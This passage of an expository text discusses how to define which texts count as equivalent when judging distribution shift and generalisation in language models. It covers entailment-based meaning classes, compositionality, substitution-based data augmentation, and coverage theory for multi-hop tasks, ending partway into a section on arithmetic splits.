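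If the training set consists entirely of "The cat chased the dog" and the test set entirely of "The dog chased the cat", whether there is a distribution shift depends on which texts count as equivalent. When texts with the same words are equivalent, there is no shift, because both sentences belong to one class, which has probability 1 in both sets. The two distributions don't overlap if texts must have the same meaning to be equivalent.

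The task decides which of these relations is useful. A topic classifier can ignore word order, but a system that has to say which animal ran away can't. A proof in *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (2022) uses the general principle: if the best prediction is the same for every member of a class, then it can be computed from the class alone. If the model also has the same average loss $\ell_c$ on every text in class $c$, and there is no shift relative to the relation, then

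$$\mathbb E_q[\ell]=\sum_c q(c)\,\ell_c=\sum_c p(c)\,\ell_c=\mathbb E_p[\ell],$$

so the model does exactly as well on the test distribution as on the training distribution.

Real models often break the condition on the loss by performing differently on equivalent texts. For example, a model might answer 98% of questions about active sentences correctly but only 80% of questions about their passive versions. If the share of passives rises from 10% to 50%, its accuracy falls from 96.2% to 89%, even though the distribution of meanings may not have changed. The equivalence relation describes which differences should not matter for the task, so a fall in accuracy without a shift in the distribution over classes shows that some of those differences still affect the model's accuracy.

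### Same string or same topic

The strictest relation anyone would normally use counts two texts as equivalent only if they are the same string, which makes nearly every sentence new. Even this is not strict enough for some purposes, because one string can have several meanings. Pagin and Westerståhl's *Compositionality II* gives the example "Old men and women were released first from the occupied building", in which the women may or may not be old. It also discusses the philosopher Charles Travis's sentence "Smith weighs 80 kg", which may be true of Smith undressed in the morning and false of him after lunch in heavy clothes. A test sentence can therefore match a training sentence exactly and still need a different answer. Counting the surrounding context as part of the text avoids this problem but makes exact matches even rarer.

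Topic and genre are at the coarse end of the scale. If every text has exactly one topic label, "has the same label as" is an equivalence relation, and a text is new if its topic never occurred in training. But all three sentences about the cat and the dog have the same topic, so this relation is too coarse for any task that depends on who did what.

Labels also overlap. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives examples from image benchmarks, where a picture labelled "African bush elephant" can count as OOD because the training label was "African elephant". Texts are harder still because one text can be about several things. An article on a football club's debts shares a topic with a match report and with a bank's annual report, but those two share none with each other, so "shares a topic with" is not transitive. Giving every text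 a single label restores transitivity, but it relies on labels that human annotators only moderately agree on.

### Same meaning

Kuhn et al. treat two answers as equivalent if each entails the other. By this test, "The cat chased the dog" is equivalent to "The dog was chased by the cat" but not to "The cat chased the dog down the street", because the longer sentence entails the shorter one but not the reverse.

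To automate the test, they use a DeBERTa model trained to recognise entailment. Its input includes the question with each answer, because "Paris" makes a statement only in reply to a question such as "What is the capital of France?" The algorithm compares each new answer with one member of every existing class and opens a new class if none matches. Comparing with a single member is enough only because sameness of meaning is transitive. They checked 300 generated answers by hand and found that the classifier judged equivalence correctly 92.7% of the time on one question-answering dataset and 95.5% on another.

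The test does worse when the two answers differ a lot in form. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, collected 1,000 pairs of correct answers in which one was much longer than the other, such as "It is Paris" and a full sentence naming Paris as the French capital. Entailment models gave these pairs an average score of only 0.29, where 1 would mean full equivalence. They gave 0.27 to pairs that matched a full sentence with the bare name from the answer key. These pairs are harder than a typical sample of answers, so the figures don't contradict the earlier accuracy rates. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared classes produced by two-way entailment with classes made by a human annotator. Two versions of the method scored between 0.61 and 0.89 on several measures of agreement, where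 1 is perfect.

A better classifier would remove some of these errors, but people also disagree about what counts as "same meaning". *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) describes a question and a directive that function as paraphrases in conversation, as "Could you shut the door?" and "Shut the door" do. The annotation scheme in *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022) instead treats pairs as non-paraphrases if they serve the same function but differ in meaning.

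Even a perfect test of whether two texts mean the same thing would be a poor guide to what a model should be able to handle, because most new sentences also have new meanings. "The cat chased the hamster" has a new meaning for a model trained on sentences about the cat and the dog, and so does nearly every sentence in tomorrow's newspaper. Grouping texts by meaning helps to find rephrased copies of test items in the training data, but we would still have to decide which new meanings the model should be able to handle.

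In mathematics, by contrast, the relation treats too many texts as equivalent. *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) defines two texts as equivalent when one is true if and only if the other is, and proves that this is an equivalence relation. Taken literally, this makes all true sentences equivalent, so we should require the condition to hold in every possible situation, not just the actual one. But arithmetic is the same in every possible situation, so "2 + 2 = 4" and "17 × 24 = 408" would still be equivalent, and a model that had seen the first would have nothing new to learn from the second.

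### Same answer after a permitted edit

According to the same 2025 paper, users can choose the equivalence relation to suit their needs. Having the same correct answer is much too coarse a criterion on its own, because it sorts all film reviews into two classes, positive and negative, so no review would ever count as new. Researchers therefore combine it with a list of edits that should leave the answer unchanged. Two texts are then equivalent if some series of these edits, or their reversals, turns one into the other.

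CheckList, a method for testing language systems, includes invariance tests of this kind, which check whether a model treats members of the same class alike. For example, a tester might replace one city with another in a complaint about an airline and check that the predicted sentiment stays the same. Contrast sets use small edits that do change the correct answer, to check whether a model separates neighbouring classes. Swapping "cat" and "dog" in "The cat chased the dog" keeps the same words but changes which animal was chased.

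Counterfactual invariance defines equivalence by an attribute of the text or its writer rather than by a list of edits. It requires that a model would have made the same prediction if, for example, the writer's gender had been different and the text had changed accordingly. A text is then equivalent to every version of it that the same situation could have produced under different values of the attribute. Normally only one of these versions exists, so researchers must write the others or make assumptions about how the data arose.

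Grouping texts by permitted edits comes closest to explaining why the question about the fnurzle is easy. If we can rename an object and change its colour or texture without affecting what happens when it falls, the question belongs in the same group as ordinary questions about dropping a glass vase, and is familiar in that sense even though its exact wording is new.

Choosing the edits is difficult because their effect depends on the task. Replacing the city in an airline complaint usually doesn't change the sentiment, but it can change the answer to where the plane landed. Even within one task, a safe edit can have exceptions. "The pizza was as good as in Naples" is high praise, and replacing Naples with a town known for bad food would remove the praise. So someone who knows the task well has to judge whether each edit is safe, and the relation covers only the variations that person thought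 of.

Hoche and colleagues count two replies as equivalent if they give the same factual answer to a particular question, which avoids listing edits by hand. "Paris" and "Paris, on the Seine" are equivalent as replies to "What is the capital of France?" but not as replies to a question about rivers. They sampled several replies from a language model to each of many factual questions, and a second model marked each reply as correct or incorrect. They then trained an encoder to place two correct replies close together and an incorrect one further away. Using this encoder in existing methods for estimating a model's uncertainty improved results in 120 of 126 test settings. Their best variant reached a mean AUROC of 76%, compared with 68% for the strongest earlier method.

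This training relies on the assumption that all correct replies to a question mean the same thing. That assumption suits questions with a single factual answer, but "Name a city in France" has many correct replies that are not equivalent. Still, the results suggest that it is easier to judge whether two texts are equivalent as answers to a specific question than whether they mean the same thing in general.

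### Swapping synonyms

Substitution is one way that a finite amount of experience could cover an unlimited number of sentences, which none of the relations above explains. A single equivalence between two expressions makes indefinitely many pairs of sentences equivalent. For example, someone who knows that "biblioklept" means "book thief" can understand any sentence containing "biblioklept" by reading "book thief" in its place.

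This works if meaning is compositional, that is, if the meaning of a complex expression depends only on the meanings of its parts and the way they combine. Pagin and Westerståhl, in *Compositionality I*, state this formally. Let $\mu$ assign meanings to expressions. For every grammatical rule $\alpha$ there must be an operation $r_\alpha$ on meanings such that

$$\mu(\alpha(u_1,\dots,u_n))=r_\alpha(\mu(u_1),\dots,\mu(u_n)).$$

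Two expressions are synonymous if $\mu$ gives both the same meaning. The logician Wilfrid Hodges showed in 2001 that a semantics is compositional exactly when replacing parts of an expression with synonyms never changes the meaning of the whole, provided that the new expression is meaningful. The version of the theorem in *Compositionality I* assumes that every part of a meaningful expression is meaningful.

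One direction of the proof is immediate. If the meaning of the whole depends only on the meanings of its parts, then swapping in synonyms gives $r_\alpha$ the same inputs, so its output can't change. For the other direction, we assume that swapping in synonyms doesn't change the meaning of the whole, and use this to construct $r_\alpha$. Given meanings $m_1,\dots,m_n$, we take any expressions that have these meanings, combine them by rule $\alpha$, and let $r_\alpha(m_1,\dots,m_n)$ be the meaning of the result. This is well defined because any other expressions we could have chosen are synonyms of these, so by assumption the results are synonymous too.

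The theorem requires only a relation of synonymy, not a theory of what meanings are. Compositionality therefore limits what a new sentence can mean only to the extent that the language has synonyms to exchange. A language without synonyms is trivially compositional, because it has no synonyms whose exchange could change a sentence's meaning.

Substitution must also respect grammatical structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) gives an example from the philosopher Peter Geach. "Plato was bald" means the same as "Baldness was an attribute of Plato", but replacing the first with the second in "The philosopher whose most eminent pupil was Plato was bald" produces nonsense, because the words "Plato was bald" don't form a unit in that sentence. Grammar can also block an exchange when the structure is fine. In another of the entry's examples, "likely" and "probable"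 mean nearly the same, but "Jacques is probable to leave" sounds ungrammatical.

Quotation is a harder case. "Brother" and "male sibling" are synonymous, but replacing the first with the second makes the true sentence "'Brother' has seven letters" false. Pagin and Westerståhl resolve this by adding a second way of assigning meanings, under which an expression inside quotation marks stands for itself. Their semantics is compositional in a wider sense, in which meaning can also depend on linguistic context, but synonyms are no longer interchangeable everywhere.

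Idioms cause a similar problem. "Kick the bucket" can mean "die", but "kick the pail" cannot, even if "bucket" and "pail" are synonyms. The repair is to treat the idiom as a single vocabulary item or to form it by a special grammatical rule. No single repair fits every idiom, because "Strings were pulled to secure Henry his position" keeps its idiomatic meaning in the passive, but "The bucket was kicked by John yesterday" does not.

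These repairs save the principle, but they require us to know which occurrences are quoted or idiomatic before we swap anything. We may not be able to determine this from the string alone, without an analysis of the sentence. *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (2025) also points out a risk of circularity, because we seem to need an interpretation that is already compositional to find out which parts are synonyms. The paper avoids this by assuming that the correct labels for the task are compositional and using them to identify the synonyms.

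Researchers who use an artificial vocabulary can stipulate which words are synonyms. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) adds artificial synonyms to its training data and measures how a model's predictions change when a synonym replaces the original word. In one condition, one of the two words occurs only in very short sentences. The two words then have different neighbours, so the model can recognise them as synonyms only by their identical effect on the output. Natural text comes with no list of synonyms, so a learner would have to discover the possible substitutions from the data.

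### Chains of small changes

In *To Understand Language is to Understand Generalization*, Jang (2021) illustrates substitution with "bob ate pizza for lunch" and "bob had Dominos at noon", which he takes to mean almost the same thing. Approximate sameness is a serious problem for an equivalence relation because small differences add up. "Bob had Dominos at noon" is close to "Bob had fast food at noon", which is close to "Bob ate something around midday", and a few more steps lead to "Somebody did something". If every step preserves equivalence, then "Bob had Dominos at noon" is equivalent to "Somebody did something".

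We can force similarity to be transitive by treating all the texts in a chain as equivalent, but in a language as rich as English this may well put nearly everything in one class. Chaining edits is safe when each one leaves the correct answer exactly unchanged, since any number of them will still leave it unchanged, but small changes can add up when each edit is only approximately harmless.

*A Multi-cascaded Model with Data Augmentation for Enhanced Paraphrase Detection* (2019) uses chains of paraphrases to create extra training examples. If A is a paraphrase of B and B is a paraphrase of C, the method also treats A and C as paraphrases. This assumption can be too strong for noisy text, so the method allows at most $K$ intermediate texts in a chain. The limit is a sensible way to reduce errors, but the resulting relation is still not transitive, because two permitted chains can join to form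 one that is too long.

Another remedy is to define equivalence by a function. If $f$ assigns each text a value, such as the answer to a fixed question, then the relation $f(x)=f(y)$ is automatically reflexive, symmetric and transitive. Borderline cases are still difficult. A function that sorts statements into "about lunch" and "not about lunch" has to put "Bob ate something around midday" in one class or the other, so two sentences that differ by one word can be in different classes.

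Clustering can smooth out breaks in transitivity if they are only mistakes in judging the pairs. *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* has a language model judge pairs of texts and applies spectral clustering, which looks for groups with many links inside them and few between them, so a few wrong judgements do little harm. Clustering doesn't help with Bob's lunch, where each judgement in the chain is reasonable but the meaning still drifts.

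We can also give up sharp classes and keep the degrees of similarity. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) does this for a model's answers. It observed that the two-way entailment test separates answers that differ only in minor additions or in the order of the information, so it averages the cosine similarity between answers instead. The same approach works for comparing distributions, because maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) needs only a similarity function $k(x,y)$. If $k$ is 1 for texts in the same class and 0 otherwise, then

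$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\sum_c\big(p(c)-q(c)\big)^2,$$

which is zero exactly when there is no shift relative to the relation. Equivalence classes are thus a special case, and a similarity function with values between 0 and 1 can count two near-paraphrases as mostly but not entirely the same.

Long and colleagues compare deciding how different an input must be to count as OOD to the sorites paradox, the puzzle of how many grains one can remove from a heap before it stops being a heap. They recommend measuring the degree of shift instead, as the distance from a test image to the nearest training image. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they sorted test images by how far their content and their style each lay from the training data. The AUROC of most detectors was nearly 40% higher at the largest shift in content than at the smallest. A single score on an OOD benchmark may therefore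 reflect how distant its examples are as much as how good the detector is.

Measuring equivalence by degree of similarity works only if the similarity function captures the differences that matter for the task. Hoche and colleagues took 1,000 correct answers and changed only the key fact in each, which produced pairs like "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of France is Madrid". A standard sentence encoder gave these contradictory pairs an average cosine similarity of 0.91. With such a function, a wrong answer to a question about capitals would count as nearly equivalent to the right one.

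### Relations that run one way

An equivalence relation must be symmetric, but generalisation from one kind of text to another often isn't. A model that has learned to translate whole contracts can presumably translate a single clause from one. Learning isolated clauses is less likely to prepare it for whole contracts, where a definition on page one can fix the meaning of a word on page twenty. "Learning this suffices for that" is therefore more like an ordering, such as "is at least as tall as", than an equivalence.

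Entailment also has this one-way form, and *Reluctant Paraphrase* uses it to define paraphrase. A paraphrase need only be true in every situation where the original is true. A vague sentence can therefore paraphrase many specific ones. In one of the paper's examples, the same sentence could paraphrase a report of one attempt, two attempts or seven, though none of those reports could replace another.

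We write $t\succeq x$ if learning $t$ suffices for $x$. A relation is called a preorder if it is reflexive and transitive. We can turn any preorder into an equivalence relation by keeping only the pairs for which both $t\succeq x$ and $x\succeq t$ hold, as Kuhn et al. do with entailment. But this discards many one-way relations that matter for generalisation. For example, learning a contract suffices for one of its clauses, but not the reverse, so the two end up in different classes and the clause counts as new to a model that has mastered the contract.

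It makes more sense to keep the ordering and change the definition of "new". A test item $x$ is new relative to $\succeq$ if no item $t$ in the training set $T$ satisfies $t\succeq x$. The clause is then not new for a model trained on contracts, but a contract can still be new for a model trained on clauses. Work on semantic duplicates, differently worded training items that suffice to solve a test item, relies on a relation of this kind.

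Even this definition is too strict, because several training items can suffice together when none does alone. "All the shops on Mill Lane close at six" and "The bakery is on Mill Lane" together imply that the bakery closes at six, but neither does alone. The relation should therefore hold between a set of training items and a test item.

Which texts should count as equivalent also depends on the learner. The bakery's closing time follows logically from those two sentences, but a particular network may not combine them after training on each separately. Testing this would require training a model with and without the relevant items and comparing its answers, and the result could differ between a small network and a large pretrained one.

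## Can equivalence be inferred from the training data?

Someone choosing an equivalence relation by hand must already know which differences matter, but a learner has only its training data. In the 1950s, the linguist Zellig Harris suggested that expressions found in the same contexts belong in the same class. For example, "The cat sang" and "The wug sang" put "cat" and "wug" in the same context, which gives a reader who doesn't know what a wug is some evidence that "wug" is a noun.

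### One shared context or all of them

Clark and Eyraud (2007), in *Polynomial Identification in the Limit of Substitutable Context-free Languages*, made this idea precise and pointed out that informal versions of it confuse two criteria. Let $L$ be the set of all grammatical strings of a language, and let $lur$ be the string with the expression $u$ between a left part $l$ and a right part $r$. Under the strong criterion, $u$ and $v$ are interchangeable everywhere:

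$$\text{for all } l,r:\quad lur\in L \iff lvr\in L.$$

Under the weak criterion, they share at least one context:

$$\text{for some } l,r:\quad lur\in L \ \text{ and }\ lvr\in L.$$

The strong criterion is an equivalence relation, and a learner needs it to draw conclusions about the language. But a finite sample can only establish the weak criterion, which isn't transitive. Suppose the sample is "She ate bread", "She ate quickly", "They quickly left" and "They never left". "Bread" and "quickly" share a context, so a learner that treated them as interchangeable would accept "They bread left". "Quickly" also shares a context with "never", so a learner that assumed transitivity would treat "bread" and "never" as interchangeable and accept "She ate never".

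Clark and Eyraud avoid this problem by restricting the languages they consider. They call a language substitutable if any two expressions that share one context share all their contexts. One such language consists of "c", "acb", "aacbb" and so on, with as many a's before the c as b's after it. Suppose the sample contains only "c" and "acb". Both are complete strings of the language, so they share a context, and we can replace the "c" inside "acb" with "acb". This gives "aacbb", and repeating the step gives every longer string.

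Their algorithm links all substrings that share a context, treats each connected group as a grammatical category and builds a grammar from these categories. They prove that if the language is substitutable, this grammar never accepts a string outside it. If the language also has a context-free grammar, the algorithm recovers the whole language once the sample includes a suitable finite set of examples.

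Few languages are substitutable. Reizinger and colleagues trained their transformer on strings of a's followed by equally many b's, a language that is not substitutable without a c in the middle. "a" and "aab" share a context, because adding "b" to them gives "ab" and "aabb", but replacing the first "a" of "aabb" with "aab" gives "aababb", which is not in the language. English is not substitutable either, as "They bread left" shows, so in natural text a shared context is evidence, but not proof, that two expressions are interchangeable.

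### Making new examples by swapping fragments

In *Good-Enough Compositional Data Augmentation*, Andreas (2019) calls the substitution rule "obviously wrong" as a general principle of language, but his method, GECA, uses it to add artificial examples to an ordinary network's training data. If two fragments occur in the same context somewhere in the data, GECA creates new examples by replacing the first with the second in other contexts. From "The cat sang", "The wug sang" and "The cat daxed", it produces "The wug daxed" but not "The sang daxed".

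A fragment can have gaps, so "puts … down" can replace "picks … up". It can also include parts of both the input and the output, so a swap changes both at once and gives the new input a suitable output. For example, if an English–Spanish dataset pairs "I sing" with "Canto", "I sing marvelously" with "Canto maravillosamente", and "I dax marvelously" with "Dajo maravillosamente", GECA pairs "I dax" with "Dajo".

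Andreas tested GECA on SCAN, an artificial dataset that pairs commands such as "walk left twice" with sequences of actions. In one test, "jump" occurs in training only on its own, and the model must then carry out longer commands that contain it. Without GECA, a small recurrent network got none of them right. GECA added 395 examples to the original 12,620, and accuracy rose to 87%. Only 5% of the test commands were among the added examples, so memorising them can't explain most of the improvement.

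The evidence for these swaps came from three training examples in which "run", "walk" and "look" also occur alone. Without these examples, there would be no basis for GECA to treat "jump" like the other verbs, and Andreas expects accuracy would fall back to zero.

The gains on natural questions were smaller. GeoQuery contains 880 English questions about US geography, each paired with a formal query. When the test set contained only query patterns absent from training, GECA raised accuracy from 39% to 49% for queries in the database language SQL. On Scholar, a similar dataset, accuracy stayed at 3%, which Andreas attributes to how rarely its queries reuse the same parts.

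The swaps are probably better when more of the surrounding context must match. For GeoQuery, Andreas required the rest of the example to be identical, and 98 of the 100 artificial examples he checked had a query that matched the question. For Wikipedia text, he required only two words on either side to match, and 51 of 100 artificial sentences made sense. One of the others places an ancient stone monument "in the night sky". Wikipedia also covers far more topics than GeoQuery, so the looser rule may not be the only cause. Still, loosening the rule will allow more bad swaps, even though it helps to find swaps in natural text, where long contexts seldom recur.

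Later methods choose the new examples differently. *A Short Survey of Systematic Generalization* (2022) describes one that replaces the fixed rule with a neural network that learns how to recombine examples. *Simple and effective data augmentation for compositional generalization* (2024) reports that sampling new meaning representations, the formal side of each pair, gives better results than GECA.

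### Why exchanging two words is safer than replacing one

Replacing one word with another can make an example incorrect even when both words belong to the same category. Akyürek and Andreas (2022), in *Compositionality as Lexical Symmetry*, illustrate this with questions about pictures. Suppose a picture shows one yellow object and one green object, and the answer to "How many yellow objects?" is 1. If we change green to yellow everywhere, the picture has two yellow objects and the answer 1 is wrong. If we instead swap the two colours in both the picture and the question, the picture still has one object of each colour, the question now asks about green objects, and the answer is still 1.

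Their method, LexSym, uses a lexicon that gives each symbol a type and records which symbols correspond, as the word "yellow" corresponds to yellow patches in a picture. They call a dataset compositional relative to a lexicon if the correctness of an example depends only on the types and correspondences of its symbols. Let $f$ be an exchange of symbols that preserves both. If an example $x$ is correct, then $f(x)$ must be correct too, because $f$ preserves everything that correctness depends on. The proof doesn't require knowing the rules by which the symbols combine.

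The guarantee depends on the lexicon. If the lexicon gave every symbol its own type and listed no correspondences between symbols, any dataset would count as compositional, but there would be nothing to exchange. LexSym infers types by linking words that share a context, as Clark and Eyraud do, and infers correspondences from symbols that often occur together. An error in either can produce wrong examples. LexSym also exchanges only single symbols, so it can't create examples longer than those it starts with.

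Even so, ordinary networks trained on the extra examples did about as well as specialised architectures on COGS, a test of turning sentences into logical formulas. They also achieved the best results at the time on a visual question answering test.

### Functional equivalence and coverage

Exchanging "yellow" and "green" preserves the correctness of an example, but the two words don't mean the same thing. Knowing which fragments always lead to the same output helps predict the output for a new input. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses this equivalence between fragments to define what a model can learn by pattern matching alone.

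Let the task be a function $f$ that takes a sequence of $\ell$ tokens and returns one token, and let $D$ be the set of inputs in the training data. Choose some of the $\ell$ positions. A fragment fills the chosen positions, and a context fills the others. Two fragments are functionally $k$-equivalent at these positions if:

- $D$ contains both fragments in at least $k$ of the same contexts, and
- $f$ gives the same output for both in every context that they share in $D$.

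The substitution graph has a node for every possible input. An edge joins two inputs if they differ only in fragments that are functionally $k$-equivalent, so each edge represents a swap that the data support. The $k$-coverage of $D$ contains the observed inputs and every input that a path of edges connects to one of them.

True functional equivalence, where two fragments give the same output in every possible context, is an equivalence relation. The training data contain only some of these contexts, the same difficulty Clark and Eyraud describe for grammar.

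### A worked example

Suppose each input names a person, a relation and an attribute, such as "Ann, mother, birthplace". This is a two-hop task, because the answer takes two steps:

$$f(x_1,x_2,x_3)=f_2\big(f_1(x_1,x_2),\,x_3\big).$$

The first step, $f_1$, finds out who Ann's mother is, and the second, $f_2$, looks up where that person was born. The learner sees only the inputs and the final answers. It doesn't know that Ann's mother, Tom's aunt and Sue's boss are all the same woman, Mary, or that Raj's friend is Paul. It has five observations:

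| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| Ann, mother, birthplace | Leeds |
| Tom, aunt, birthplace | Leeds |
| Ann, mother, job | nurse |
| Sue, boss, car | Fiat |
| Raj, friend, job | teacher |

"Ann, mother" and "Tom, aunt" share the context "birthplace" and have the same output there, so they are functionally 1-equivalent. "Ann, mother" and "Raj, friend" share the context "job", but their outputs differ, so they are not equivalent. No other fragments are equivalent, whichever positions we choose. The four descriptions and three attributes in the data allow seven more inputs:

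| Unseen input | Did both steps occur in training? | Is it in the 1-coverage? |
|---|---|---|
| Tom, aunt, job | yes | yes |
| Ann, mother, car | yes | no |
| Tom, aunt, car | yes | no |
| Sue, boss, birthplace | yes | no |
| Sue, boss, job | yes | no |
| Raj, friend, birthplace | no | no |
| Raj, friend, car | no | no |

We reach "Tom, aunt, job" by starting from "Ann, mother, job" and swapping the description, which gives the answer "nurse". The usual definition of in-distribution for such tasks is much broader, since it requires only that every step of the computation occurred somewhere in training. "Sue, boss, job" meets this definition because the fourth observation used the step from Sue's boss to Mary, and the third used the step from Mary's job to "nurse". But nothing in the data connects Sue's boss with the nurse. Five of the seven inputs are in-distribution by the usual definition,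 and only one of these five is in the coverage.

A sixth observation, that Sue's boss was born in Leeds, would link "Sue's boss" to the other two descriptions of Mary. The coverage would then include three more unseen inputs: Sue's boss's job, Ann's mother's car and Tom's aunt's car.

Being in the coverage does not guarantee a correct answer. Suppose the fifth observation had instead been that Raj's friend was born in Leeds. With $k=1$, the friend's description would be equivalent to "Ann, mother", and swapping the two would lead to the wrong conclusion that Paul is a nurse. Choosing $k=2$ guards against such coincidences, but no two descriptions in the example share two contexts, so the 2-coverage contains only the observations.

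### Accuracy rises with the number of shared contexts

Chang and colleagues tested this account on two-hop tasks with 50 tokens, where $f_1$ and $f_2$ were random tables to remove other regularities that a model might use to generalise. They allowed 70% of the entries in each table to occur in training and sampled the training inputs from the combinations of these entries. They trained GPT-2 models from scratch, so the models had no earlier knowledge of language. The main model had 96 million parameters.

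One test set contained new combinations of two steps that had each occurred in training. A control set contained inputs with at least one step that had never occurred in training.

With 5,000 training examples, about 8% of the roughly 61,000 permitted combinations, every input in the first test set was in the 1-coverage. A learner that inferred equivalence from a single shared context could have answered all of them, but GPT-2 needed more evidence. For a model trained on 10,000 examples, the researchers grouped the test inputs by the highest $k$ for which each was in the $k$-coverage. Over 50,000 passes through the training data, accuracy rose much faster for inputs with a high $k$ than for those with a low $k$.

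Accuracy on the control set stayed at chance, about 1 in 50. We learn little about GPT-2 from this, since no learner can work out an entry of a random table from the other entries. The difference between high and low values of $k$ is better evidence for the account. The experiment did not test inputs like "Sue, boss, job", which have familiar steps but lie outside the coverage, because all the new combinations were in the 1-coverage.

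The model's internal representations fit the same pattern. Pairs $(x_1,x_2)$ with the same hidden intermediate result had similar representations, which clustered more tightly when $k$ was higher. When the researchers replaced a representation from one of these clusters with one from another input, the model's answer tended to change accordingly, which suggests the model uses the clusters to compute its answers.

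Chang and colleagues suggest that this could explain why language models struggle with rare combinations in natural data. Such a combination may be in-distribution in the usual sense but have too few shared contexts for the model to learn the equivalence.

### How much data does full coverage require?

We can roughly estimate how the required number of training examples $N$ grows with the number of tokens $n$. There are $n^2$ pairs $(x_1,x_2)$, and a random $f_1$ sends about $n$ of them to each intermediate result. There are $n^3$ possible inputs, so the probability that a given pair occurs with a given $x_3$ in training is about $p=N/n^3$. Two pairs therefore share about $np^2$ contexts on average. When this number is small, the probability that they share at least $k$ contexts is roughly $(np^2)^k$, ignoring constant factors.

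For full coverage, the swaps should connect all $n$ pairs that have the same intermediate result. In a random graph with $n$ nodes, this requires a chance of about $1/n$ for each edge, leaving out logarithms. Setting $(np^2)^k=1/n$ and solving for $N$ gives

$$N\approx n^{\,2.5-0.5/k}.$$

The exponent is 2 for $k=1$ and 2.25 for $k=2$, and it approaches 2.5 as $k$ grows. Chang and colleagues prove that a training set of this size is enough, up to logarithmic factors. For $k\ge 2$, they also prove that a somewhat smaller one is very likely to be insufficient for some two-hop tasks.

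To measure the exponent, they varied the number of tokens from 50 to 200. For each number, they looked for the smallest training set that let the model reach 99% accuracy on new combinations within 100 passes of reaching 99% on the training data. The exponent was 2.26, close to the prediction for $k=2$. At that rate, doubling the number of tokens requires about 4.8 times as much data.

The exponent was 2.13 for a model with 68 million parameters and 2.28 for one with 1.5 billion, so making the model over 20 times larger did not slow the growth in the data it needed. An exponent measured with Mamba, a different architecture, also fell within the predicted range.

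The agreement with the theory is less exact than it may seem. Nobody fixed GPT-2's value of $k$ in advance, so any exponent from 2 to just under 2.5 would have fitted the theory. The smallest training sets also have a margin of error of up to 25%, which could change the exponent by about 0.2 over this range of tokens, so the small differences between the three model sizes may be noise.

### When one variable acts through two paths

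The swaps in the example work because the answer depends on the first two tokens only through the person they identify. Suppose we add "form of address" to the attributes. Ann calls Mary "Mum", and Tom calls her "Auntie", so the relation now helps to identify Mary and also affects the answer directly:

$$f(x_1,x_2,x_3)=f_2\big(f_1(x_1,x_2),\,x_2,\,x_3\big).$$

"Ann, mother" and "Tom, aunt" are no longer functionally equivalent, even though both refer to Mary. "Ann, mother" can still be equivalent to "Ben, mother" if Ben is Ann's brother, but evidence about mothers no longer helps with aunts. The data therefore support fewer swaps, and the same number of examples gives smaller coverage. Chang and colleagues call this problem path ambiguity.

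They tested it with random tables, as before. On the ordinary two-hop task with 50 tokens, GPT-2 failed on new combinations until it had about 20,000 training examples, when its accuracy became nearly perfect. When $x_2$ acted through both paths, GPT-2 failed under the same training conditions, even with 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 permitted combinations. A model with 1.5 billion parameters did no better.

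After 36,000 passes through the data, the smaller model reached 96%, but it still had no common representation of the intermediate result. In terms of the example, it represented Mary the mother and Mary the aunt separately. A model can answer correctly this way, but researchers who look inside it for a single representation of Mary will not find one.

Chain-of-thought training teaches a model to write out intermediate results before the final answer. In the example, it would write "Mary" before "nurse". Such training greatly reduces the data needed for longer chains of steps. On a three-hop task, the exponent fell from 2.58 to 1.76, and it was then nearly the same for tasks with two, three and five hops. Chang and colleagues explain that writing out each result turns one long computation into a series of single steps.

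Chain-of-thought training also improved accuracy when a variable acted through two paths, but the model did not reach perfect accuracy under conditions that were enough for it to do so on the ordinary two-hop task. Its representations of the intermediate result depended partly on $x_2$. The researchers suggest that writing "Mary" both times does not show the model when two descriptions of her should lead to the same answer, because the answer still depends on the relation.

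### Generalisation beyond coverage

The definition of coverage applies only to tasks with fixed-length inputs and single-token outputs. Even without these limits, it would be difficult to apply to ordinary prose, because two fragments can count as equivalent only if all the rest of the input matches. No training text is likely to match the fnurzle question in everything but a few replaceable words, so the question almost certainly lies outside the strict coverage of any corpus. A looser match, such as GECA's two-word window, would extend coverage but allow more wrong swaps.

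The random tables also lack many regularities of real tasks. Chang and colleagues describe two other ways to generalise, both of which can take a model beyond its coverage. One uses a general property of a function. For example, a model that has learned that the order of two arguments doesn't matter can give the same answer when they are swapped. The other reuses an operation in several places. In language, someone who knows how to find a person's mother can apply the same step twice to find the person's grandmother. The two-hop task didn't allow this kind of reuse because $f_1$ and $f_2$ were different tables, so learning the first didn't help with the second.

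They also use coverage to interpret the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often fails to infer "B is A". Such training gives no evidence of functional equivalence for the reversed statement, so a learner that relied only on pattern matching should fail. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it on a model trained on natural text.

If a model succeeds outside its coverage, Chang and colleagues conclude that it used some mechanism other than pattern matching, so such a success cannot refute their account. Their firmest predictions are for tasks where no other mechanism is available. Ordinary addition allows other mechanisms, since the order of the numbers doesn't matter and the same operation applies to every column of digits.

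## How is the boundary drawn in arithmetic and other synthetic tasks?

In a synthetic task such as addition, known rules generate every example. If both numbers have at most three digits, there are 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 possible questions, each with one correct answer that a short program can check. A researcher who trains a model from scratch also knows which of these questions it has seen. Film reviews and news articles offer none of these advantages, so it should be easy to draw the line between ID and OOD inputs for addition.

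The line can indeed be exact, but someone still has to choose the feature that defines it.

### Three sums

Take the sums 555 + 444, 999 + 001 and 2000 + 3000. The first involves no carrying. In the second, the units column produces a carry that passes through the tens and the hundreds. The third has longer numbers but no carries. Now suppose that a model trains on every sum of numbers up to four digits that meets one condition:

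| Condition on the training sums | 555 + 444 | 999 + 001 | 2000 + 3000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both numbers have at most three digits | ID | ID | OOD |
| No column produces a carry | ID | OOD | ID |
| Neither number is between 500 and 599 | OOD | ID | ID |
| The answer has at most three digits | ID | OOD | OOD |

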